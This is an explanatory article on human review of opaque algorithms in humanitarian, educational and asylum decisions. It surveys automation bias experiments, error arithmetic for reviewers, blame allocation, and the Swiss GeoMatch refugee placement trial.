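# Human review of opaque algorithms in humanitarian and educational decisions

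## What human review of an algorithm is for

Human review of an algorithm is a safeguard in which a member of staff sees the algorithm's output and can accept, change or reject it before the organisation acts on it. This is usually called human-in-the-loop. Aid agencies, asylum offices, schools and education ministries commonly promise such review when they use software to help decide who gets assistance, where people will live, whom to investigate or what mark an essay deserves.

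An aid worker is enrolling families for emergency cash. According to its poverty score, one household is slightly too well off to qualify, and she must turn the family away or overrule the score. In a secondary school, a counsellor opens a list that puts a fourteen-year-old girl's risk of dropping out at 81%. He must decide whether to call her parents and move her into a support class, or leave her alone.

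Both of them can override the algorithm, that is, depart from its output. Neither built the model, and most likely neither could explain how it arrived at its number. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a guide for aid staff from May 2026, puts the share of humanitarian practitioners who regularly use AI tools at 75%, and the share of organisations with a formal AI policy at under a quarter. (The first figure covers AI tools of every kind, not only scores about people.)

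### Five purposes

*Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), complains that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely state what they want the human to do. Without a stated job, nobody can tell whether the person is doing it well. The article lists nine possible jobs, some of them rather cynical, such as preserving employment. Five purposes matter most in aid and education.

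The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and began taking money from their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers contributed, and a 44% error rate is still terrible for fraud accusations. These wrong accusations were false alarms, cases the algorithm flags although nothing is wrong. Aid agencies worry at least as much about exclusion errors, in which people who qualify for help are left out.

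A reviewer may also know facts that the model lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical risk score that assumes blood transfusions are available. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Similarly, an aid worker may know that a household's only earner died after the survey, in which case following the household's score would be a mistake even though it fit the survey data.

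Human review also allows for moral judgement: a reviewer may refuse to act on an output even when it is accurate. For example, if pupils from one housing estate do leave school early more often, a teacher can accept that statistic and still object to counting a pupil's address against them.

The person affected by a decision may also want to appeal to a human who will listen, give reasons and perhaps reopen the case. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people found a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. This gives organisations an incentive to show that a human is involved, whether or not that person does anything. A reviewer who cannot understand the model can still write a plausible justification afterwards, and the family receiving it has no way to tell.

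Finally, review can fix responsibility, so that somebody answers for the outcome.

One arrangement can serve some of these purposes and fail others. An official who signs four hundred letters a day gives every recipient someone to write to but catches almost no errors. A statistician who investigates a few dozen cases a month may discover that the model underrates widows without ever meeting one. Review can also vary within a single process. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a recruitment system in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected with a click because of a low automated score. An aid agency that sends staff to visit only the households its model selects has the same problem, because it will find families who were wrongly included but not those who were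 wrongly left out.

### Opacity, and the difference between understanding and checking

A model is opaque when the person using it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) separates three causes: a company or state keeps the workings secret, the user lacks the technical training to read them, or the machine-learning model is too large and complex for a person to follow. A contract clause can end secrecy and a training course can teach users to read the workings, but neither does much to make a network with millions of parameters easier to follow. Simple models can be opaque too. An agency might hide a basic points formula from its own field staff for a defensible reason, which is that families will conceal a motorbike if they learn that owning one lowers their score by four points.

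Better review may not require more transparent models. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer, and that knowing how a model reasons seldom does so. Their main example is a maze. If a program reports only that the maze has a way through, a person has to solve the maze herself to check. If the program also draws the path, she can trace it and confirm the answer within seconds, without learning how the program found it. However, a drawn path that runs into a wall does not prove that there is no other way through. By contrast, the weights of a large linear model show exactly how it reached its decision, but nobody can use them to establish that the decision was right.

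Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from published experiments in which people received AI advice with explanations. In five tasks, the explanation allowed verification, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone in all five. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people given only a recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were published, so the pattern deserves somewhat less weight, though it is hard to explain away entirely.

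Checking an output means comparing it with evidence from outside the model to judge whether it is right. A neural network that reads birth dates off scanned identity cards is opaque, but a clerk holding the card can check its output in five seconds. A rule for predicting dropout might give a pupil one point for each week of absence and two for failing mathematics, and flag anyone with five points. This rule is easy to follow, but when it flags a pupil, nobody can yet check whether that pupil will leave school three years later.

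Scores about people's futures are mostly like the dropout rule. Fok and Weld note that such outcomes depend partly on chance and on circumstances that are unknown to the human and missing from the model's data. If the school responds to the score by helping the pupil, and the pupil stays, the prediction may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the help worked. The counsellor can still check the inputs by finding out whether the absences were real and whether they came from a broken leg.

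### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines an effective overseer as someone who has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls their own attention and actions, and intends to do the job properly. For a caseworker with a queue of scores, these conditions become roughly five requirements.

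The reviewer needs independent evidence, which is information about the case that the algorithm did not produce, such as a transcript, an essay or a home visit. The order in which she sees the evidence and the algorithm's score also matters, because people who see a score first tend to notice whatever agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues mention the option of withholding the output until the reviewer has formed her own view. Automation bias is the broader tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and psychologists have measured it in many experiments.

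Competent review depends more on knowledge of the subject than on knowledge of software. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy points out that a water engineer, a child protection specialist and a data analyst will each catch different mistakes in the same output. Practice on the system's known errors also seems to help people find new ones.

Time for review can run out quickly, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) shows. In four workshops, specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left under 15 seconds an answer. Many participants still went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops recorded participants' experiences rather than their accuracy, so it is not known how many wrong marks they missed.

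Reviewers need real authority to override an algorithm. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no difference, such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything. Reviewers also need to be able to override safely. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's digest of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), includes the ability to act "without fear of repercussions" among the conditions for effective oversight. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy wants staff to document every override, because the records show where a model underperforms, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. An agency could also ask for a one-line reason for a random share of acceptances, so that agreeing with the algorithm does not always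 mean less paperwork.

Feedback on past decisions may be the hardest to supply, because outcomes can take years to appear and individual outcomes can mislead. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications that are identical on paper, one from a borrower who repays and one from a borrower who defaults. Trusting the algorithm was equally sensible in both cases, even though the outcomes differed. Useful feedback therefore has to draw on many cases. One source is a sample check, in which staff thoroughly test a small share of outputs, including ones that nobody questioned, to estimate how often the whole system errs. Repeated sample checks can also reveal distribution shift, which occurs when the world changes and a model's training data becomes a poor guide to current cases. For example, a drought may ruin farmers whom last year's survey recorded as comfortable.

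### When review adds errors

Review can make decisions worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and warns that overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own. Simple arithmetic shows that even small errors by overseers can outweigh the benefits of review.

Suppose an algorithm produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs and 10% are wrong, so 100 are wrong and 900 are right. The reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. The errors left at the end are

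100(1 − d) + 900f.

Without review there are 100 errors. Review therefore helps only if 100d is larger than 900f, so d must be more than nine times f.

| Reviewer | d | f | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs overturned | Errors left | Outputs followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.02 | 50 | 18 | 68 | 93.2% |
| Hasty | 0.3 | 0.05 | 70 | 45 | 115 | 92.5% |
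| Guessing | 0.07 | 0.07 | 93 | 63 | 156 | 93.0% |

The hasty reviewer finds almost a third of the mistakes but leaves the agency with more errors than it started with. The guessing reviewer represents anyone without independent evidence. If her overrides are unrelated to which outputs are wrong, d and f are equal, and each override is nine times as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one.

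The last column is the adherence rate, the share of outputs that reviewers follow. Organisations can count it easily, but it is nearly the same for all three reviewers. Reviewers with an adherence rate of 93% can remove a third of the errors or increase them by half. If the rate is exactly 100%, though, review is changing nothing.

Whether a reviewer reduces errors depends partly on how good the algorithm is. If a share p of its outputs is wrong, and she corrects a share d of those but wrongly overturns a share f of the correct ones, she reduces errors only when d/f exceeds (1 − p)/p. That threshold is about 2.3 when 30% of outputs are wrong and 49 when 2% are. So a reviewer who was useful when the agency installed a mediocre model can add more errors than she removes after an upgrade, even if she corrects and overturns outputs at the same rates as before.

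Some errors are often worse than others, but the calculation weights them equally. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all rejections from a cash programme, 100 of them exclusion errors, and that turning away a family in need does five units of harm while paying a family that does not qualify does one. Without review, the harm is 500 units. The hasty reviewer leaves 70 exclusion errors and pays 45 families by mistake, which reduces the harm to 395 units and makes the review worthwhile. Review helps less when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can spot a wrong mark or placement and replace it with another wrong one.

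If a full check takes 20 minutes but staff have only two minutes per case, they can fully check a tenth of the cases. If they choose those cases at random and make no mistakes, they would find about 10 of the 100 errors. Fully checking every case would take about 333 hours instead of 33. Staff could instead spend two minutes on each case, which may well be why the hasty reviewer rushes.

Reviewers can catch more errors by checking the cases most likely to be wrong. If a screening step picks out 100 cases of which 40 are wrong, checking them perfectly leaves 60 of the batch's 100 errors. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, likewise calls for heavier oversight of riskier processing and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere. But screening requires some way to identify likely errors, and a model's confidence is a poor guide to the errors it makes confidently. Fully checking a random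 sample of 100 cases instead would remove few of the batch's errors but would give a usable estimate of the error rate. Ten errors in the sample would suggest a true rate between about 5% and 18%.

These numbers also bear on the claim in the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's guide that checking an output is never worse than acting on a mistaken one. At a 10% error rate, random checking takes 200 minutes for each error found, and at 1% it takes about 33 hours. Spending 33 hours is worthwhile if the error would leave a family without food, but it is probably a poor use of a teacher's time if the error would send one pupil an unnecessary study-skills leaflet.

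### Who takes the blame

A reviewer without evidence, time or authority will not catch many errors, but she can still be useful to the organisation by taking the blame for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares her position to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, and so protects the system.

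Elish's first case is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, misjudged it and shut off pumps that should have stayed on. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. A presidential commission later documented systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Elish argues that blaming the operators does more than create a scapegoat, because it also protects the technology's reputation as faultless. Similarly, an agency that blames one careless caseworker for wrongly rejecting a family has no reason to examine the model.

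How well the idea applies to offices and schools is less certain. Elish discusses a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, so the operators escaped blame. Errors in aid and dropout scores also tend to surface slowly, but every approval records a caseworker's name in a database, which makes her easy to identify.

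*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how limiting people's options affects how responsible they feel. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system left six, four, two or only one of them selectable. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever they chose. Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, including those with only two. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Nothing was at stake in the simulation, but the finding is uncomfortable because a designer could make reviewers feel responsible for decisions they do not control by adding a worthless second option.

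A named person still gives the affected party someone to hold to account. A family that has lost its cash transfer cannot argue with a software vendor on another continent. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy wants a named human behind every AI-informed decision, partly because nobody catches an error that nobody is responsible for. This seems to meet the need for appeal, provided the named person can reopen the case or pass it to somebody who can. It is a much weaker way of assigning blame. Crootof and colleagues would hold a reviewer responsible only if she had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision, and a caseworker with two minutes and no file lacks at least the time and the information. The manager who set the two-minute quota and the official who bought the model had more control over the result than she did. An agency could name the caseworker in its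 decision letter as the person to call, and the manager as the person responsible for the decision.

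## Experiments on people checking AI advice

### False prompts in a flight simulator

Psychologists first measured automation bias in aviation, where computers had begun to announce problems that pilots used to find by reading their instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half also had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and map were always right.

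The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that came without a prompt, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

Overall, the aid still helped, raising correct responses from about 84% to about 89%. On average, the students underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. The errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

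Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Five other indicators could have confirmed or ruled out a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, but then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

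Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students who flew alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference. Neither did printing the word "Verify" next to each instruction, or telling students in training that they must verify. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. These results are discouraging for agencies that rely on a second signature or a banner asking staff to check the score.

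### Risk scores without a gauge to check

The students could have caught every error by looking at another part of the screen. A score about someone's future offers no such gauge. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each read short profiles of 25 American criminal defendants and estimated the chance that the defendant, if released before trial, would be rearrested or miss a court date. Some participants also saw a risk score from a machine-learning model. Green and Chen graded each estimate with the formula

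1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant did either of these things and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast earns 1, and an estimate of 50% always earns 0.75.

People without the score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the score by itself averaged 0.807. Seeing the score improved people's estimates, but only 24% of those who saw it did better than they would have by copying it. The more confident participants were in their own predictions, the worse they did, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw.

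Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* tested several ways of presenting the score in a larger experiment the same year, with 1,156 participants in the bail task and 732 in a similar task about loan defaults. No version led people to rely on the score more when it was accurate and less when it was not. One group learned the true outcome after every prediction, but in the bail task it did no better than people who had never seen the score, which fits the earlier point that people learn little from single outcomes.

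In the bail task, participants averaged 0.768 and the model averaged 0.803. Of the defendants in the sample, 32.3% had been rearrested or missed court, so someone who answered 30% every time would have averaged about 0.78. The average participant did worse than that, and the model did only slightly better. The participants were overseeing a weak predictor of a very noisy outcome, which is roughly the position of a school counsellor with a dropout score.

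### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

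On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between set options (g = −0.27). The combination did better than both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the pooled studies shows both patterns. It used the same design for two tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate at each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better by accepting its every answer. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The error arithmetic in the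 previous section is consistent with this.

These comparisons concern accuracy, and an agency may want a human involved for other reasons, such as hearing appeals. They suggest that an agency should measure how accurate its staff and its model each are alone. Otherwise it cannot know whether its reviewers are more like the bird classifiers or the hotel-review readers.

Human involvement can also make a system more popular but less accurate. In an online experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), two thirds of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones. Keeping a human in the loop raised that share by 7 percentage points but made the final decisions less accurate.

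The same pattern appears with generative AI in the newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. The human audits of the agents' work were small. For poverty or dropout scores, the 2024 analysis is probably the better guide, since the newer one left out experiments with simple predictive models.

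### Time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers would catch more errors if they had more time. They recruited 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

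Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring. They counted automation bias whenever an expert's unaided answer was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's final answer was also wrong. An answer was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test requires. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen. To measure it, the researchers modelled each final answer as a weighted mix of the expert's unaided estimate and the AI's. With equal weights, an expert who had said 20% and then saw 40% would settle on 30%.

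| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct answers that became wrong | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The countdown made experts rely more on the AI. It did not make them abandon more correct answers, but the wrong answers they ended with were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues base that last difference on 19 cases in each condition and report no significance test for it.

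Some anchoring is sensible, because averaging two independent estimates usually improves on either. The experts did get closer to the truth on average. But they also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less far, and that should worry a hospital.

The automation bias rate in this experiment, 38 cases out of 560 or about 7%, cannot be compared directly with the 65% in the flight simulator because the two figures have different denominators. The simulator figure covers only wrong instructions, while the pathology figure covers every image, including the many on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The AI's advice also turned 29 wrong answers into correct ones, fewer than the 38 it turned from correct to wrong, so the experts did slightly worse with it on the yes-or-no question of the 25% line. Some answers would probably have changed in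 both directions without the advice, because people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart, but the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how many.

Rosbach and colleagues review earlier experiments on time pressure and acknowledge that the results conflict. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) had people predict students' performance with an AI's help, and found that those with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction. Participants who knew something about the task found it easier to move away from the prediction. Rice and colleagues (2008) also found that people depended more on automation when hurried, but Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people relied on it less when time was critical.

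The task may explain the difference. Estimating a share of cells by eye, or a pupil's results from a record, is slow and uncertain, so when time is short, the easiest option is to use the AI's number. If a person can see the answer almost at once, reading and weighing the advice is the slow part, and someone in a hurry may skip it. This is a conjecture, since the experiments also differed in other ways. If it is right, hurried staff will rely most on scores like the ones aid agencies use, because working out a household's poverty from a survey form is also slow and uncertain.

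A countdown on every image is also an artificial kind of pressure, because it stops people from choosing how to divide their time. Pathologists and caseworkers feel rushed because of the number of specimens or files waiting, but someone with forty files and an afternoon can still spend half an hour on one that looks odd and approve the others with little scrutiny.

### Why explanations often fail

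The usual proposal for helping reviewers is to show them an explanation of the model's output. In the bail and loan tasks, Green and Chen showed one group which facts had raised or lowered each score. That group was no better than the others at adjusting its reliance to the score's accuracy. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

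One reason, which Fok and Weld gave, is that such explanations rarely let anyone verify the answer. A reviewer who knows that three earlier arrests raised a defendant's score still cannot tell whether this defendant will turn up in court. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for software flaws, similarly summarizes the research on people as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the output is easy compared with solving the task alone.

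Suppose a teacher needs ten minutes to mark an essay properly. An AI gives the essay a low mark and explains that the structure is weak. To check that, she still has to read the whole essay, so the explanation has saved her no time, and she may be tempted to accept it without checking. If the AI instead points to two paragraphs that contradict each other, she can confirm the fault in a minute, but she has then checked only the fault that the AI found. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) warn in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that tired users of highlighting tools tend to look only at what the tool has highlighted.

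The 2026 meta-analysis seems to contradict this, because AI assistance improved people's performance, compared with working unaided, by more when the AI gave explanations. The result is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without in other ways. It is also weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors, because when an AI is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people to follow it will raise their average score.

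People checking AI advice might do better with arguments for both sides than with an explanation for one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 192 online participants answered two-option questions that were hard for non-specialists, with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. This improved their accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. The approach might be worthwhile where accepting a wrong output does far more harm than doubting a correct one, as with rejections from a cash programme.

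In a second experiment, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Extra time for checking may therefore help little if the reviewer spends it looking for evidence that the AI is right. An aid worker who knows before visiting a home that the model rated the family comfortable could easily notice the television and miss the empty cupboard.

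Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and unaided people. Much of the gain seemed to come from people using their own knowledge to answer the questions they could and deferring to the model on the rest. Cross-examining the model seems to have added little, since on factual questions people who continued past one exchange were less likely to be right.

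### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to withhold the advice until the reviewer has committed to an answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it forces people to think before they can defer. Green and Chen tested it in their larger experiment, where one group made a prediction from the profile alone, then saw the score and predicted again. This produced more accurate predictions than any other way of presenting the score, in both the bail and the loan tasks.

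*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche's review finds that people who form their own view of a case first use the recommendation more appropriately and decide more accurately. A likely reason is that reviewers can then compare their own judgement with the AI's and look more closely at cases where the two differ widely.

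Deciding first improved predictions but did not teach people to recognise a bad score, because the decide-first group still did not rely on the score more when it was accurate. A good explanation lets people check a score with less work than doing the task themselves, whereas deciding first requires them to do the task every time, which removes most of the time the algorithm was supposed to save. An agency could reserve this method for the most important decisions or for a random share of cases. A caseworker's first opinion is also not independent of the model's score if she sees only the survey answers that the model used, because she will repeat any mistake in them.

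### Discrimination that no single case reveals

Some errors cannot be seen in any single file. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals handle such errors in an experiment published in 2025. About 1,400 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from a system designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their own biases also affected their choices, even when the advice was fair.

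Even a careful recruiter can miss this bias. A recruiter who sees a woman ranked just below a man can nearly always find something in the two CVs to justify the ranking, which may even be right. The bias shows up only when someone compares hundreds of rankings. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which monitors overall results, and they give fairness between groups as an example of what overall results can show. An education ministry worried about biased scores should probably pay an analyst to examine the full data before it asks each teacher to watch for bias.

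Reviewers can also introduce bias. The model in Green and Chen's bail experiments did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race. In the experiment with 554 people, when the score was higher than what people would have guessed unaided, it influenced their estimates 26% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants also predicted a risk above the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants. Part of this came from participants adding weight for prior convictions that the score already included.

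### Professionals doing their own work

Much of this evidence comes from people with no stake in the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the effect comes from participants who have no reason to review the advice properly.

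It is reasonable to suspect that expertise protects people from automation bias, but thirteen studies are too few to settle the question. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked for predictions, which are harder than judgements about the present, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from expertise and how much from the task. This matters for schools and aid programmes, where many of the scores are predictions. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were also experts doing familiar work. Among the pathologists, though, those with more experience relied less on the AI.

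*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), provides the most encouraging evidence, and it comes from a real workplace. Call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system display the wrong score for some of the calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

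Unlike the Mechanical Turk workers, the screeners heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, so a low score on an alarming call would have stood out. The study shows that staff can notice a malfunction without understanding the model, provided they know the case. It does not show that they could catch the tool's ordinary mistakes, because a score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, and a correctly calculated score can still be badly mistaken about a child.

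People can also err by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The public followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% and the cadets at 3.9%. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was the more common mistake. A campaign to make reviewers more sceptical could therefore easily lead them to make more mistakes overall.

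### What the experiments leave out

Laboratory and online sessions usually last less than an hour, but a caseworker may use the same score for two years. In that time she could learn its tendencies or stop reading the files. Vaccaro and colleagues note in 2026 that their pooled results do not establish how working with AI affects learning or people's skills over time.

Errors are also far more common in many experiments than an agency would hope to see in practice. The AI in the pathology study was highly accurate on only about half the images, and the language model in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment was wrong on a quarter of the questions. If a tool is wrong once in two hundred cases, a reviewer might go weeks without finding an error, and her attention would very probably drift. She may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in experiments where errors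 were frequent.

In another respect, these experiments may be too pessimistic. Most participants in the bail study had little information beyond what the model had already used. A teacher has watched the pupil all year, and an aid worker may have met the family. Ordinary experiments exclude this kind of knowledge so that everyone judges the same material, but it may be the best reason to have a reviewer.

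Participants in these experiments also had no manager to reprimand them for overriding a score too often, and they never had to explain to a mother why her cash transfer had stopped. Fear of blame could make real staff more careful, or it could make them stick to the score because that is easier to defend.

Researchers need to know the right answer to grade people's decisions. Green and Chen could use only defendants whom a court had released, because nobody knows what the detained ones would have done if released. Agencies' own records also lack the outcome of the rejected option. Field trials that assign real cases at random, like the Swiss trial on refugee placement, are one of the few ways to fill this gap.

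## Placing refugees in Swiss cantons

Switzerland distributes asylum cases among its 26 cantons roughly by population. Of every 1,000 cases, about 179 go to Zurich and two to Appenzell Innerrhoden. Officers at the State Secretariat for Migration (SEM), the federal asylum authority, choose the canton from the records without meeting the family. They consider the family's wishes only in narrow circumstances, such as close family ties or a medical need. The law restricts moves between cantons, so the choice can affect a refugee's working life for years. Earlier Swiss research found that placing refugees on the side of the French–German language border that matched their language more than doubled their employment over the first five years.

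GeoMatch is an algorithm that recommends where to place refugees so that more of them find work. The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed it. Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration (SEM) tested it on real cases from January 2020 to June 2023. GeoMatch recommended a canton only after SEM had granted protection, so it had no part in deciding asylum claims. The trial is useful for judging human review because officers received two kinds of recommendation, one optimised and one close to random, without knowing which was which.

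### How GeoMatch chooses a canton

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in the trial, which had a separate prediction model for each canton. Each model estimated the share of the next three years that a refugee would spend employed there, using only gender, age, marital status, date of arrival, nationality, native language and the size of the case (the family or single person whom SEM places as a unit). The Swiss register does not record education, occupation, work experience or knowledge of the local language, though all help predict employment.

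The models are boosted decision trees. A single tree sorts past refugees into groups with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 30 or married, and predicts the average outcome for each group. The software then fits a second small tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on, and adds up the trees' predictions. An officer could not realistically follow one of these sums, let alone compare the sums for all 26 cantons.

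GeoMatch averages the predictions for the adults in each case and passes the results to an optimiser, which assigns cases to cantons to maximise total employment. A family may therefore be sent to a canton that isn't its best. Suppose Zurich and Jura have one place each. The first family would work 30% of months in Zurich and 28% in Jura, and the second would work 25% in Zurich and 10% in Jura. Sending the first family to Zurich and the second to Jura gives a total of 40, while the reverse gives 53, so GeoMatch would send the first family to Jura. Even if an officer correctly judged that this family would do better in Zurich, overriding the recommendation would lower total employment.

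Cases arrive one at a time, and SEM has to place each before it knows who will come next. The optimiser therefore simulates future arrivals and recommends the canton that least disrupts the plan for placing them. It must also keep to each canton's quotas, overall and for several nationality groups. The officer sees the recommended canton and accepts or overrides it.

### The trial

The trial covered "free" cases, in which no family tie, medical need or other rule required a particular canton. These made up about a third of placements among adults in SEM's fast-track procedure. For each case, a computer randomly selected whether the officer saw GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton drawn at random from the places open under the same quotas. The random draw approximated how SEM normally places free cases. The screen looked the same either way, and neither officers nor refugees knew which procedure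 had produced the canton.

Each group had its own copy of the quotas, so each canton received the same share of both groups' cases. GeoMatch could therefore improve results only by changing who went to which canton, not by sending more people to the cantons with the most jobs.

The main analysis, published in September 2026, covers 2,000 cases, of which 1,001 had a GeoMatch recommendation. More than half of the adults came from Afghanistan, and 16% were women.

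| Outcome | Cases placed in | Control group | Gain, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months employed over three years | 2020–2023 | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| Share of months employed over three years | 2022–2023 | 22.3% | +3.9 | 1.11 to 6.68 |
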